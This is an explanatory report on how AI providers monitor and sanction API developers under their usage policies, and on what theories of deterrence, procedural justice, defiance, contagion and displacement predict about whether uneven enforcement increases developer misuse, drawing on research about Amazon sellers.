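# How AI providers' uneven enforcement of usage policies affects misuse by API developers

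## How AI providers set and enforce rules for API developers

An application programming interface, or API, lets one computer program use another. Companies that run large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell access to their models through APIs as well as through their own chat apps. An API developer is an outside person or company whose program sends text to the provider's servers, along with a secret key that identifies the paying account, and receives the model's answer. The developer may be one person with a hobby project or a firm whose whole product, such as a tutoring service or a tool for drafting contracts, runs on the provider's model.

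Each AI provider makes API access conditional on a usage policy, a binding list of prohibited uses, and enforces it with warnings, limits, suspensions and bans. Providers do not always treat similar conduct alike, sometimes for good reasons. Whether this unevenness makes developers less willing to follow the rules is hard to answer directly, because most of the relevant research is about sellers in online marketplaces, social media users and criminal offenders. How far the findings apply to API developers depends on how providers enforce their policies against them.

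Developers are responsible for their customers' conduct as well as their own. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits text to its models, including the end users of products that developers build on Claude, the company's model. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract for API customers, the developer is responsible for all activity under its account. Anthropic may suspend the developer when one of its users breaks the policy, and the developer must defend Anthropic if that user's violation leads a third party to sue. Developers bear this responsibility partly because every request from a developer's product arrives under the developer's key, so the provider cannot tell the product's users apart unless the developer passes on information that distinguishes them.

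### From a flagged request to an appeal

Suppose a small company sells a study assistant that runs on an OpenAI model, and a subscriber starts asking it how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Classifiers, automated systems that sort text into categories, score the requests for risk. Providers also look for patterns in how somebody uses the service, apart from any single message. OpenAI analyses both content and behaviour, and its help pages list misuse of API keys and abnormal usage among the reasons for a warning. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the policy page for its Gemini API, describes a similar automated scan, for which Google keeps prompts, context and outputs for 55 days.

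If a project keeps showing suspicious activity, Google may then refer it to staff, who use set guidelines to confirm or correct the automated decision. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* likewise describes human review as a possibility. Neither description rules out a first penalty imposed without human review.

According to OpenAI's documentation of the checks it introduced with GPT-5, OpenAI may first hold back an answer to the study assistant while it runs further tests, and cancel the answer if it fails them. If the account keeps crossing high-risk thresholds, the API returns an error and OpenAI emails a warning. If the requests continue past a stated deadline, usually seven days, the developer's whole company loses access to the model. If the developer attaches a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, to every request, OpenAI can instead block only the subscriber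 responsible. OpenAI cannot currently lift such a block, and it leaves the developer to stop the subscriber from coming back under a new account.

Google's enforcement steps for the Gemini API are, in order, an email about the developer's use, temporary usage limits, temporary suspension and account closure. Google describes closure as a last resort for serious violations, and closure can extend to other Google services. Anthropic's policy lists warnings, throttling (slowing an account down), limits, suspension and termination. According to its appeals page, Anthropic issues API warnings when violations across the developer's entire account reach certain thresholds, so violations by the developer's customers count along with the developer's own.

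OpenAI's GPT-5 checks come closest to a fixed sequence. Elsewhere, the companies write that they "may" take each step, so they can skip some. OpenAI weighs legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations. Anthropic's contract lets it terminate a developer for a breach only after giving 30 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem. But it needs only a reasonable belief that the developer or any of its users has broken the rules to suspend the developer. It promises "reasonable efforts" to give written notice and accepts no liability for the developer's losses.

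A developer who thinks the provider has made a mistake can appeal. Google includes an appeal link in its suspension and closure notices. OpenAI includes one in its warning, suspension and closure emails, and cautions that a review does not guarantee reinstatement. Anthropic asks banned users to log in with the banned account and fill in a form, and lets members of a paused organisation request a review after logging in. Appeals matter because detection is sometimes wrong. In *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI says it expects its safeguards to flag legitimate security research occasionally. Suspending a developer who broke no rule is called a wrongful suspension, or false positive.

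Providers cap how many requests an account may send in a given period, mainly to ration computing capacity. In PYMNTS's *Amazon Says AI Rate Limits Are For ‘Fair Access,’ Not Capacity Constraints*, however, Amazon rejected a report that it capped use of its AI platform because it was short of capacity. Either way, these rate limits divide a finite service among customers, whatever they do with it. A rate limit becomes a sanction only when a provider lowers it in response to a suspected violation, as Google does with its temporary usage limits. A developer who complains of throttling may therefore be describing congestion rather than enforcement.

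### Rules against harm and rules about access

Usage policies contain two kinds of rule. Harm rules forbid uses that hurt other people, such as fraud, cyberattacks and weapons work. Commercial and access rules govern who may use the service and on what terms. Anthropic's policy puts many of its commercial and access rules in a section headed "Do Not Abuse Our Platform", which bans unauthorised resale, access from unsupported countries, training an AI model on Claude's outputs without permission, and using another account to return after a ban. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, require prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models.

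A developer can break an access rule without harming anyone. In *Project stuck with "policy violation" warning for 2+ days*, a post on Google's developer forum, the owner of a Gemini project blamed unofficial third-party tools for the flag on the project. A developer can also break an access rule through its customers. In *Account Deactivated in Error*, a 2026 appeal on OpenAI's forum, a developer in Britain suspected that its account had been deactivated because of where some of its end users were located.

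The distinction between safety rules and commercial rules is sometimes unclear, especially for bans on training rival models. OpenAI says it has such a ban for safety, because a model trained on another's outputs can acquire its capabilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's contract puts its ban in the same clause as a ban on building competing products, which suggests a commercial reason. Both motives can be real, and a developer may reasonably suspect the commercial one. Ban evasion is also hard to classify, since someone who returns after a suspension may be a fraudster or may have been wrongly suspended.

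Claims about misuse depend heavily on which kind of rule developers break. A developer who feels mistreated and starts sharing an API key with a friend breaks a rule but harms nobody, except perhaps the provider, while one who starts selling a phishing tool exposes other people to harm. Evidence that uneven enforcement leads to more key sharing would not show that it leads to more phishing tools.

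### API accounts, subscriptions and cloud access

There are three routes to the same model, and people often quote evidence about one as though it described another.

Providers' commercial terms cover API accounts, while separate consumer terms cover chat subscriptions. Anthropic, for example, applies its consumer terms to the Free, Pro and Max plans, even when subscribers use the programming tool Claude Code through them, but applies its commercial terms when Claude Code runs through the API. Losing an account also affects more people when it belongs to an API developer, who may lose a product and leave all its customers without service, than when it belongs to a subscriber, who loses a personal tool. A help page for individual ChatGPT users, in which OpenAI reserved bans for egregious behaviour in very limited circumstances, is therefore a poor guide to what API developers can expect.

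The two routes overlap. Some services resell consumer subscriptions as if they were API access, which Anthropic's policy explicitly forbids. One person also often holds both kinds of account. The developer in Britain, for example, reported losing a $200 ChatGPT subscription as well.

Cloud companies provide the third route. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Claude and other models through its Bedrock platform, where the company that wrote the usage policy may never see a violation. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* holds customers responsible for their end users' inputs, as Anthropic does, but AWS may itself check for breaches of its own rules and the model makers'. By default, Anthropic has no access to what customers send or receive on Bedrock or on Google's equivalent, Vertex AI. Microsoft monitors the use of OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud for violations of a Microsoft code of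 conduct.

This separation has started to weaken with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. According to the security research firm Securosis, customers can use these models on Bedrock only if they agree to let their data leave AWS's security boundary and go to Anthropic. For older models, developers on Bedrock still deal mostly with AWS on enforcement.

### Four forms of uneven enforcement

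Enforcement is uneven when providers treat similar conduct differently. Treatment can vary between similar developers, over time, and between providers, and a provider's practice can differ from its stated rules.

OpenAI may treat two developers differently even when they send it the same suspicious cybersecurity traffic. It may temporarily cut off a developer's whole organisation if the developer has not set up safety identifiers, but if it has, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. If a developer has arranged for OpenAI to keep none of its data, OpenAI may also refuse individual requests as they arrive. OpenAI publishes these rules, and their clear purpose is to spare innocent customers when it can tell them apart. Enforcement is still uneven, and a small developer that had not read the rules would not know why it lost access when a competitor did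 not.

Anthropic has loosened its rules on political work over time. It once restricted political content broadly. In August 2025 it narrowed the restriction to deceptive or disruptive uses and to voter and campaign targeting, after users complained that the blanket approach hindered policy research and civic education. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that since November 12, 2026, campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting either. A consultant who used Claude to tailor honest appeals to individual voters in October 2026 therefore broke a rule that no longer applied in December. However, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of that revision as clarification rather than new rules, including a new section on deceptive campaigns that brings together existing prohibitions.

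Providers also change how they enforce their rules. According to the changelog in its usage policies, OpenAI required developers to register their applications until late 2022, when it switched to monitoring for violations. It has since brought back prior review for services that pass on direct access to its models. Anthropic appears to have lowered its threshold for acting, at least on paper. In its June 2024 *Usage Policy*, it reserved the right to act if it learned of a violation, and under the current version it may act if it suspects one.

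The fullest comparison of providers' policies is now dated. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) examined line by line the policies of 30 organisations that make AI models and found 127 distinct categories of prohibited use. Anthropic's policy named 69 of them, OpenAI's 46, and that of the startup Writer 14. Disinformation or misinformation appeared in 26 of the policies, political content in nine and weapons in seven. These counts probably overstate how much the rules differed in effect, because Klyman recorded a category only where a policy used nearly identical wording, and most policies also had a general ban on illegal uses, which would cover many uses they did not list.

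Some of those differences have since narrowed, and new ones have appeared. Eight of the 30 policies prohibited legal, medical or financial advice; OpenAI and Anthropic now both allow it if a qualified professional takes part. In 2024, both companies prohibited political campaigning, while Google did not. OpenAI still prohibits it, so the consultant with the tailored appeals could lose an OpenAI account for work that Anthropic's current rules permit.

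The last form, a gap between stated rules and practice, is the hardest to establish. According to OpenAI's help page, a closure notice contains the reason for the closure. In a forum post titled *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a developer in Kazakhstan reported that a notice of March 30, 2026 named no policy, and that OpenAI rejected the appeal within a day, again without naming one. The post gives only the developer's side.

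Klyman pointed out that a company in a restricted industry could negotiate its own contract with a provider, leaving regulators and the public to believe that the published policy still applied. It was also unclear how much deals with cloud companies and other distributors changed the published rules. Providers are now more open about such agreements. Anthropic's policy allows for contracts that tailor its restrictions to certain government customers, and OpenAI's allows for case-by-case exceptions for specific partners. Neither policy names the customers that have these exceptions, so a developer who sees a competitor doing something prohibited cannot tell whether the provider allowed it or failed to enforce its rules.

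How much such gaps matter is debatable. In an online post with the same title as the paper, Klyman suggested that most companies and users are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy even where enforcement is patchy. However, Klyman studied the text of policies and did not measure compliance. Strict enforcement can also deter independent researchers who test models for safety flaws.

### Why outsiders rarely see enforcement

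Enforcement against API developers is harder for the public to see than moderation on a social network, where readers can notice that a post has been removed. API traffic passes privately between two companies' servers, and a suspended developer's customers see only that the product has stopped working. The measures described in OpenAI's 2024 report under the European Union's Digital Services Act include disabling links to shared chats, keeping custom chatbots out of its store and removing forum posts, all of which affect material that other people can see.

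Providers disclose more about enforcement than they used to. In 2023, according to Klyman, only three of ten leading model makers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they took enforcement action. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now publish their enforcement steps and appeal routes, but they keep the working details private. OpenAI's pages mention thresholds without giving their values, and Anthropic's transparency figures combine bans for violating the usage policy, the terms of service and the supported-region rules into a single total.

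Even a detailed count of bans would not be enough for an outsider to show that enforcement is uneven. The outsider would also need to know about developers who did the same things as the sanctioned ones but kept their access. Forum posts come only from sanctioned developers aggrieved enough to write, who may leave out what they did. The provider's logs cover both groups, but Anthropic's contract, for example, makes the content of those logs the customer's confidential information.

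## What theories of compliance predict about uneven enforcement

Uneven enforcement could make developers less willing to follow the rules by lowering the expected penalty for a violation, making the provider seem to have no right to obedience, angering those it penalises, or causing honest firms to lose business to dishonest ones. It could also leave developers' willingness unchanged and only send some of them elsewhere. Economists, psychologists and criminologists have theories about each possibility, and the theories differ on which developers will respond.

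### The expected cost of a violation

Deterrence is compliance that comes from the expected cost of getting caught and punished. In the economic version of the theory, a developer compares what it would gain from a violation with how much the violation would add to its risk of suspension. Complying does not bring that risk down to zero, because providers sometimes suspend developers who broke no rule. A developer therefore gains by violating when

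g > (p_v − p_c) × S

where g is the gain from the violation, p_v is the chance of suspension the developer perceives if it violates, p_c is the chance it perceives if it complies, and S is its loss from a suspension. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, trace this treatment of mistaken punishment to a 1986 paper by the economist Png.

Suppose a suspension would cost a developer $50,000 in lost sales and rebuilding work. The developer expects a 20% chance of suspension if it breaks a rule and a 2% chance if it does not. Breaking the rule adds 18 percentage points to its risk, so the threat of suspension deters any violation worth less than $9,000 (18% of $50,000). The table shows how three changes would affect that threshold. All the figures are invented.

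| Situation | p_v | p_c | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20 | 0.02 | $50,000 | $9,000 |
| More wrongful suspensions | 0.20 | 0.08 | $50,000 | $6,000 |
| Provider catches half as many violators | 0.10 | 0.02 | $50,000 | $4,000 |
| Easy switch to another provider | 0.20 | 0.02 | $20,000 | $3,600 |

In this model, wrongful suspensions lower the threshold as much as missed violations do. Raising p_c by six percentage points lowers it by $3,000, and so would reducing p_v by six points. Easy switching lowers the threshold the most of the three changes, even though the provider's enforcement stays the same.

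Punishing the innocent and failing to punish the guilty are equally harmful only if developers are risk-neutral, meaning they care about average outcomes and not the spread around them. Rizzolli and Stanca show that wrongful punishment does more harm when people dislike risk, because a fine hurts an innocent person more than it hurts someone who can offset it with the proceeds of a crime. They tested this on students in Milan, who started with €10 and could take another €10 from a stranger. Thieves paid a €10 fine if caught. When every thief paid, stealing brought no profit, but 29% of the students still stole. That share rose to 81% when half the thieves escaped the fine, and to 87% when all the thieves paid but so did half the honest players.

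In a second study, with 144 new participants who each decided once, the last two figures were 75% and 92%. The difference disappeared when Rizzolli and Stanca adjusted the starting money to make theft equally attractive in both cases. The students therefore seem to have responded to the payoffs, with no extra objection to wrongful fines themselves. They knew the exact odds, and the error rates were extreme.

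API developers have to estimate their chances of being penalized, and their estimates can be far off. Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, reports that taxpayers' fear of getting caught bore no relation to their actual risk. Developers have little evidence beyond complaints from people who say they did nothing wrong. Such complaints could raise a developer's estimate of p_c without changing its estimate of p_v, which would weaken deterrence even if the provider rarely made mistakes.

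Even accurate beliefs about risk may not change behaviour much. In a paper on perceptions of deterrence, the research firm NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment above its speed and severity as an influence on compliance, but describes deterrent effects as typically weak. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, reach a similar conclusion from research on crime. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change in behaviour better than its size.

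### Which wrongful suspensions weaken deterrence

Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, distinguishes mistakes about what somebody did from mistakes about who did it. A speed camera that misreads speeds will fine some careful drivers, which makes careful driving less worthwhile. A camera that misreads number plates may fine a driver for somebody else's speeding, but if this is equally likely whether or not the driver also speeds, it gives the driver no reason to speed.

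AI providers can misjudge what a customer did or identify the wrong customer. For example, a classifier might take a security firm's legitimate testing for an attack, or a provider might wrongly link a developer to a banned customer's account. The developer would run that second risk however it behaved. If mistakes of identity added six percentage points to both probabilities in the example, the threshold would stay at $9,000, or fall to $8,460 after accounting for the fact that a provider cannot suspend the same account twice.

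Misjudging whether an act broke the rules does not always weaken deterrence either. The formula gives the developer only two options, but many developers can choose how carefully to comply. Drawing on earlier work on negligence, Lando argues that people who can adjust their conduct will often take extra care to avoid punishment. A company that sells a study assistant might block every question about infectious disease, which would reduce violations but give biology students a worse product. If enforcement were so erratic that caution made no difference, the company would have no reason to be careful, but Lando thinks this happens only under restrictive conditions.

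*The effect of type-1 error on deterrence* (Lando and Mungan, 2018) later challenged the view that wrongful punishment weakens deterrence as much as a missed violation does. The fall from $9,000 to $6,000 therefore applies most clearly where the provider misjudges what a developer did and the developer faces a nearly yes-or-no choice, such as whether to resell access.

### Random and predictable unevenness

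Now suppose that a provider monitors half its developers closely and barely monitors the rest. Violators in the first group face a 38% chance of suspension and those in the second a 2% chance, so the average is still 20%. If developers do not know which group they are in, each faces the same average risk as before, so a risk-neutral developer makes the same choice and the threshold remains $9,000.

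If developers do know, the threshold rises to $18,000 for the first group and falls to zero for the second, whose developers face a 2% risk whether they violate or comply.

Concentrating enforcement on half of developers could raise or lower total violations, depending on how much developers stand to gain. If each could make $5,000 by breaking a rule, enforcing it evenly would deter all of them, while concentrating enforcement would deter only half. If each could make $12,000, enforcing the rule evenly would deter nobody, while concentrating enforcement would still deter half.

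*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that police who want to minimise crime may do best to concentrate checks on an arbitrary group and tell its members that they will be checked. In the paper's example, 50 of 100 citizens will commit a crime unless they are certain that the police will catch them, and the police can check only 50 people. If the police check people at random, all 50 offend. If they instead check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, and eye colour is unrelated to criminality, only the 25 potential offenders with blue eyes offend.

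The argument depends on people being unable to change groups easily, as with groups defined by eye colour. An API developer may be able to change groups by opening another account, buying access from a reseller or moving to another provider. Predictable unevenness is much less likely to reduce violations among developers who can do that.

Theorists disagree about whether secrecy about enforcement helps. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, argues that police should announce where they are when they are few, so that drivers at least obey the limit there, and should keep quiet when they are plentiful or fines are high. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2022) favours random audits over predictable ones when people can hide what they do. Calford and DeAngelo (2020), in *Ambiguity & Enforcement*, find that hiding the odds of being caught deters people who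 dislike uncertainty but encourages those who like it. In their laboratory experiment, participants tended to like uncertainty when the enforcer's aim was to prevent violations, so hiding the odds backfired. An AI provider therefore cannot assume that concealing its enforcement thresholds will deter developers from misuse.

Some uneven enforcement is deliberate and has a good reason. Scholz describes regulators who overlook minor violations by firms with good records but impose large penalties on intentional violators. American workplace-safety offices that worked this way reduced injuries more efficiently than less flexible offices. OpenAI similarly considers a developer's earlier violations, so two developers may get different penalties for the same conduct.

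### Three kinds of developer

The simple deterrence model assumes that every firm knows the rules and weighs the consequences of breaking them. After two decades of research on regulation, Scholz concluded that the model describes only a small but important part of how firms behave. Scholz's alternatives to the model suggest three kinds of API developer.

A careless developer breaks rules by mistake, perhaps because it has not read the policy or does not watch what its customers do. Scholz found that American workplaces became safer after inspectors imposed penalties, but that the size of the penalty had little effect. Scholz attributes this to inspections drawing managers' attention to dangers they had overlooked. A warning may likewise be a careless developer's first sign that anything is wrong. When the provider misses a violation, the developer remains unaware of it, and heavier penalties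 would not help much.

A competitive business knows the rules and will follow them if its rivals do. It most resembles the developer in the formula and should respond to changes in all four quantities.

A deliberate criminal signs up to break the rules, for example by building a phishing tool, and has no legitimate product to lose. If replacing an account costs $500, even a 90% chance of suspension deters only violations worth less than $440. Wrongful suspensions make hardly any difference because the criminal never meant to comply.

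One firm can fit more than one description. It might be careless about its users and quite calculating about resale.

### Procedural justice

Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale Law School, argues that people often obey a rule because they think the authority behind it is legitimate, meaning that it has a right to expect obedience. They judge legitimacy largely by procedural justice, which is how fairly the authority seems to make and explain its decisions, whatever the outcome.

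In Reimagining the Internet's *Justice That We Can Trust with Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler*, a podcast interview, the legal scholar Tracey Meares explains the four criteria that people apply:

- **Voice:** they can give their side of the story.
- **Neutrality:** the authority decides openly, on the facts and without bias.
- **Respect:** it treats them with dignity and takes their rights seriously.
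- **Trust:** they can expect it to mean well by them in future.

A developer who never learns which rule it broke, like the one in Kazakhstan, may reasonably doubt the provider's neutrality and wonder whether anybody listened, even if the closure was correct. Uneven enforcement most obviously violates neutrality, but neutrality may not matter most. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* (*Albany Law Review*) found that the legitimacy of courts depended most on whether people thought judges were trustworthy and concerned about them, and less on voice and neutrality. If developers judge providers in the same way, they might resent a perfectly consistent provider that ignored their appeals more than a somewhat inconsistent one that took them seriously.

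The theory predicts that a competitive business will pass up some profitable violations if it considers the provider fair. Otherwise, it will start weighing the profit against the risk of a penalty. A careless developer should put more effort into fixing a problem if the provider's warning was fair. Fair treatment should have little effect on a deliberate criminal, who never accepted the provider's authority. The theory probably matters more for commercial and access rules than for harm rules. Most people have their own reasons not to help with fraud, but their only reason to obey a ban on account sharing may be that the provider has the right to impose it.

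It is uncertain whether companies respond to fairness as individuals do. Meares says the theory applies to all people, while Scholz leaves open whether it extends to corporations. The theory should fit a one-person business better than a large company whose lawyers handle enforcement notices.

Deterrence and procedural justice are hard to tell apart in ordinary data, because a fairer process usually makes fewer mistakes and so also lowers p_c. A provider could separate them by giving a randomly chosen group of correctly sanctioned developers a real chance to explain themselves. All sanctioned developers would receive the same penalty, and every notice would name the rule, because otherwise careless developers might improve simply by learning what it was. Deterrence predicts no difference in later violations, while procedural justice predicts fewer among those who had a hearing. Researchers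 have run related tests on offenders and social media users.

### Defiance

Procedural justice theory implies that unfair treatment removes a reason to comply. Defiance theory holds that it can also provoke violations. Sherman (1993) developed defiance theory in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* to explain why punishment reduces later offending in some cases, increases it in others and often has no effect. He defined defiance as an increase in offending resulting from "a proud, shameless reaction to the administration of a criminal sanction".

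Bouffard and Piquero (2010), in *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending*, list four conditions that must all hold for punishment to provoke defiance. The offender considers the punishment unfair, feels that it condemns the person and not just the act, has weak ties to society, and denies the shame it causes. An offender with strong ties who accepts the shame should offend less, even after an unfair punishment, while one who denies it should offend about as much as before.

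For API developers, the closest equivalent of those ties is probably their relationship with the provider and with other developers who use its models. A careless hobbyist who shares an API key and then receives a notice accusing them of fraud has few such ties and might respond by sharing more keys. A competitive business that has built its product and reputation around one provider's models has strong ties, so it would be more likely to complain and comply. A deliberate criminal will seldom think a suspension unfair, so the theory would seldom predict defiance.

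Shame is an awkward idea to apply to a company, but Sherman thought that groups could be defiant as well as individuals. If he was right, an unfair ban might provoke developers who had only read about it.

Researchers disagree about how common defiance is. Braithwaite (2018) argues that in most circumstances punishment provokes more crime through defiance than it prevents through deterrence. Bouffard and Piquero found what they called promising support for defiance theory among 212 Philadelphia men who had come into contact with the police. However, they had no direct measure of shame, so they counted men as denying it if they said they had not feared anything, such as the reactions of family or employers, after their first encounter. Contact with the police is also much more personal than an automated email.

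An increase in violations after an unfair suspension would not by itself prove defiance. A wrongly suspended developer may conclude that complying is riskier than it had thought, which raises p_c and makes violating more attractive on deterrence grounds alone. Violations that bring no profit would be better evidence of defiance. For example, if developers who felt unfairly treated began giving away methods of getting around that provider's safeguards, and fairly treated developers did not, the difference would be hard to explain by deterrence.

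### Contagion of misconduct

Developers who have never been penalised may also start breaking rules when they see rivals break them, keep their access and prosper. This is called contagion of misconduct. A study of Amazon sellers found that uneven enforcement made sellers less willing to follow the marketplace's rules, and contagion is one possible reason.

Scholz describes many taxpayers and firms as contingent compliers, who cooperate as long as they believe others are cooperating. Taxpayers comply more when they trust the government and think their fellow citizens are honest. Chester Bowles observed that most American companies would go along with price controls during the Second World War if the agency enforcing them made a credible effort to punish the small group of determined violators. On this view, enforcement mainly serves to reassure the majority that they are not being taken advantage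 of, and inadequate enforcement against the worst offenders destroys that assurance.

The deterrence formula can explain part of this effect. Suppose a competitive business could make $7,000 by reselling access without permission, which is below the $9,000 threshold. It then sees two rivals do so without apparent punishment and lowers its estimate of p_v from 0.20 to 0.15. The threshold drops to $6,500, so reselling becomes worthwhile. Reselling would also become worthwhile if the rivals took so many of its customers that its gain from joining them rose to $10,000, even if its estimate of p_v stayed at 0.20.

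Contagion is a separate theory if a business would start breaking a rule because it no longer saw why it should follow one that others ignored, even though neither its risk nor its profit from violating had changed. To test this, researchers could tell some developers about rivals' unpunished violations while credibly assuring all developers that their own chance of suspension was the same as before. They would also need a rule that rivals could break without causing complying developers to lose business.

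Competitive businesses should be the most likely to break rules because they see others doing so. Careless developers may copy a common practice, such as using an unofficial third-party tool, without realising that it breaks a rule. Criminals do not need an example to start, though they may learn from others which provider is lax.

Violations probably spread less easily among API developers than among marketplace sellers, because API developers see little of how a provider treats their rivals. A business can also start breaking a rule because it mistakes a rival's authorised exception for a failure to enforce that rule.

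### Displacement

Displacement means moving a prohibited activity to another account, provider or model after enforcement. The other theories are about whether developers remain willing to break the rules, but displacement can occur even when their willingness does not change. The Cato Institute warns that the immediate effects of enforcement can be misleading because the people it targets need time to find ways round it.

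Displacement and deterrence are partly linked, because developers lose less from a suspension when they can easily move to another provider. In the example, an alternative provider cuts the threshold to $3,600. When moving is easy, differences between providers matter more than uneven enforcement within one provider. A provider could treat all its developers identically and still lose violators to a more lenient competitor.

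A deliberate criminal is the most likely to switch providers, and may keep several accounts ready. A careless developer may switch to get its product working again, and keep the same bad habits. A competitive business might move only the work that its current provider prohibits. This can be legitimate, as it would be for the political consultant whose work OpenAI prohibits and Anthropic now permits.

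If a provider tightens enforcement and violations on its platform fall, both deterrence and displacement can explain the drop. Deterrence predicts that total violations across all accounts and providers will fall, whereas displacement predicts that violations will increase under other accounts or at other providers. A provider can check its own new accounts for returning developers, but it needs information from competitors to tell whether those who left have stopped violating usage policies.

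## Evidence from sellers and app developers on other platforms

Many businesses depend on large platforms that can suspend them, and some have complained for years that these platforms enforce their rules unevenly. The most direct evidence on how they react comes from Amazon's marketplace, where independent sellers trade under Amazon's rules. In *The Hidden Cost of Inconsistent Platform Governance*, Gawer and Harracá summarise their 2025 *Research Policy* study of these sellers. They interviewed 46 people, including sellers, Amazon employees and providers of services to sellers. They also observed nine seller events, followed online forums and social media, and analysed 680 documents from 2012 to 2024.

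App developers on Facebook and on Google's app store resemble API developers more closely, because they also build software on another company's platform. However, the evidence about them is less informative about how businesses respond when they think a platform has treated them unfairly.

### How misconduct spreads among Amazon sellers

The process that Gawer and Harracá describe starts with a gap between what Amazon declares and what sellers experience. Amazon says it is committed to a "trustworthy environment", invests heavily in preventing fraud and employs thousands of people to help sellers. Sellers told the researchers that their cases fell into a "black hole" as one department passed them to another, and that rules were unclear and changed without warning. They complained mainly about enforcement, saying that Amazon could suspend them for a minor infraction while competitors got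 away with selling counterfeits, posting fake reviews or "hijacking" another seller's product listing.

Sellers then notice that the cheats do well. In this account, strictness starts the process only if sellers also see rivals getting away with something worse.

Next, sellers who felt unprotected lost some of their trust in Amazon and came to believe that it was indifferent to their problems. Amazon calls its relationship with sellers a partnership, but one seller called it a "master-servant relationship".

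Finally, some sellers begin to justify their own rule-breaking. One compared the marketplace to a board game in which everybody else is cheating, so an honest player will probably start cheating too. Sellers call tactics that bend the rules "grey hat" and flagrant violations "black hat". Many came to see such tactics as a necessary defence against unfair competition rather than a moral failing. Each seller who starts cheating and escapes punishment sets another example for others, so the process can sustain itself.

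Sellers' behaviour ranged from full compliance to repeated misconduct. The model describes how a seller could move from one to the other, but does not predict how many will.

The sellers' accounts fit several theories of compliance. A seller who cites self-defence may think that cheating has become safer or more profitable, or that Amazon no longer deserves obedience.

*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) independently supports the claim that honest sellers lose business. It models how Amazon shoppers judge products from reviews they do not fully trust. In the simulations, fake reviews shifted sales from honest to dishonest sellers and left shoppers worse off.

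Sellers can also be direct victims of cheating, for example when a rival hijacks their listing. Being cheated may matter as much as seeing others cheat. *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (Kim and Tsvetkova, 2021) identifies both as ways cheating spreads in online games.

### What the interviews leave open

Gawer and Harracá's study is inductive, meaning they built a theory from what they heard and read instead of testing an existing one. This method is good at uncovering a process that nobody had thought to measure, but it cannot show how common the process is. The interviews might have sounded much the same whether one seller in 50 or one in three had turned to misconduct for these reasons.

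The study also cannot show how much misconduct would fall if Amazon enforced its rules consistently. Gawer and Harracá recommend clearer policies, support staff who can resolve problems, and possibly a law requiring platforms to act as fair arbiters. These changes would address the sellers' complaints, but no marketplace in the study tried them, so their effect on misconduct is unknown.

Cause and effect are also uncertain. Sellers described past events from memory and may have misremembered the order. A seller might have bought fake reviews because they were profitable and lost trust in Amazon only after getting caught. Fierce competition could also explain both the cheating and the distrust. In a crowded product category with thin profit margins, more sellers may cheat, Amazon may catch a smaller share of them, and honest sellers may conclude that it does not care.

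Some accounts are probably self-serving. A seller who admits to breaking the rules has a reason to blame Amazon, and a suspended seller has a reason to believe that others did worse. Sellers can see a rival's listing but not Amazon's file on the rival, who may already have been warned or may be selling genuine goods. The employees, events and documents can help confirm what Amazon promised and how widely sellers shared a complaint, but they are much weaker evidence that Amazon treated two particular sellers differently for the same conduct.

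A stronger test would follow the same sellers over several years and compare product categories where Amazon tightened enforcement with similar ones where it did not. This would require Amazon's enforcement records. For now, the study is better evidence that some sellers go through this process than that uneven enforcement raises the overall rate of misconduct.

### Why uneven enforcement may be hard to avoid

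Gawer and Harracá suggest that inconsistency may be endemic to platforms because their owners pursue conflicting objectives. The idea builds on *Externalities and complementarities in platforms and ecosystems*, in which Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer (2023) argue that platforms solve problems that ordinary markets handle badly, such as matching many buyers with sellers of varying quality, but that the conditions that make platforms successful also create new failures. Some participants may abuse the system to take more than their share, or the owner may abuse its dominance. Honest participants may then leave or cut quality, which hurts customers too.

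A marketplace owner wants many sellers because a wide choice attracts buyers, but easy entry also lets in cheats. Strict policing would protect buyers' trust, but it would remove some profitable sellers, and doing it carefully would cost money. An owner trying to balance these aims could easily end up harsh in some cases and lenient in others.

Mistakes could produce the same pattern, because even a platform with no conflicting aims would treat similar sellers differently if it had to judge a huge number of cases with poor information. Research on one marketplace cannot easily separate the two explanations. The difference matters for AI providers because better classifiers would reduce mistakes, but a provider that enforced its rules less strictly against lucrative customers would have to give up revenue to become consistent. Gandhi and colleagues found that platforms have limited incentives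 to police fake reviews, even though the reviews ultimately harm the platforms.

*The Right Amount of Sex* (2025), a paper on platform workers, also starts from the observation that workplace rules on platforms can be ambiguous and inconsistently enforced. It studies this "grey zone" using theories of organisational misbehaviour, which concern how people bend rules at work. If bending an ambiguous rule is simply part of getting a job done, workers may do it without having lost trust, whereas in the Amazon model rule-breaking follows a loss of trust.

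Ambiguous rules and inconsistent enforcement call for different remedies. API developers who cannot tell whether a use is allowed need a clearer rule, but if developers knowingly break a clear rule because their competitors do, they need to see the provider enforce it against those competitors.

Some rule-breaking also benefits the platform. Cini (2025) argues in *Misbehaving for Deliveroo* that food couriers' digital manipulation boosts Deliveroo's business. If so, the company has a reason to tolerate it. An AI provider could have a similar reason to tolerate a developer who resells API access without permission but pays full price for every request. It would have less reason to tolerate someone who resells a flat-fee subscription, because heavy use raises the provider's costs but not the fee.

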